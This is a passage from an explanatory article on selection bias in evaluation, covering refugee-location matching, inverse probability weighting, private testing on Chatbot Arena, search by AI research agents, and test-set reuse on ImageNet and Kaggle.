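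A correctly specified model can fail in the same way if it is fitted with a penalty. Suppose the outcome is bx plus noise at both of two locations, where x describes the person and b > 0, and nearly everyone in the data went to location B. The data then contain little information about how x affects the outcome at A. Ridge regression divides the effect of x equally between a part that applies everywhere and a part that applies only at B, so it predicts about bx at B but only bx/2 at A. A therefore looks better for people with negative x. Sending them there has a predicted gain of 0.2b per person, averaged over everyone, but no real gain. Any other large sample from the same source would lead to the same mistake.

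These examples prove that splitting can fail, but they don't show how often it does. The main simulation did not test splitting. It evaluated the decisions with models refitted to bootstrap resamples, which share much of the original noise. This reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large. Bastani and colleagues attribute the extreme bias of boosted trees to their instability, so separate data might have removed more of the bias. Corrections such as the Optimizer's Information Criterion also address the noise but not a shared mistake.

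A safer method is inverse probability weighting, which uses only the people whose actual location matches the proposed one and weights each by one over the probability of that location. It needs no outcome model if those probabilities are known and the assignment was random. However, the estimate is noisy because few people match. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 people would.

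*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the real data behind one of the original studies. Observed employment was 33.7%. The original model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and inverse probability weighting gave 14.2, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the model-based estimate was 8.4 points and the weighting estimate was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

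Bansak and colleagues see no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset the bias from choosing. Some of their other estimates exclude a gain of zero, so the matching may well help, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial bias in the model-based figures. The simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, but it doesn't show that this happened for these refugees.

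### Leaderboards and reused test sets

AI developers can also choose what to publish after seeing the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is 2.0 standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. With three versions in total, the inflation would be 0.85 standard errors. Real versions differ in quality, so testing many also helps a company find a better model. Votes collected after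 the choice would show how much better it is.

An AI agent doing machine learning research can run the same kind of search automatically. If it trains 1,000 equally accurate models with independent errors and keeps the one that scores best on 1,000 validation cases, the inflation is 4.7 points, according to the earlier table. The inflation would normally be lower if the models are small variations on one program, because their errors are highly correlated. A test set that the agent never sees during the search gives a fair score for the final model.

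Whole research fields also reuse test sets, but this has done less harm than many researchers feared. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a photograph-classification benchmark that thousands of researchers had used for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the most rounds of selection on the original test set. But the models' ranking stayed nearly the same, and the better models lost slightly less. The drop more plausibly occurred because the new images were somewhat harder.

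The best-of-K calculation supports the same conclusion. The original test set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points, and the best of 10,000 equally accurate models would score only about 0.75 points above its true accuracy. The calculation doesn't account for researchers building new models on earlier winners. But another 2019 study, by Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see their scores on one test set and the organisers rank them on another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible scores.
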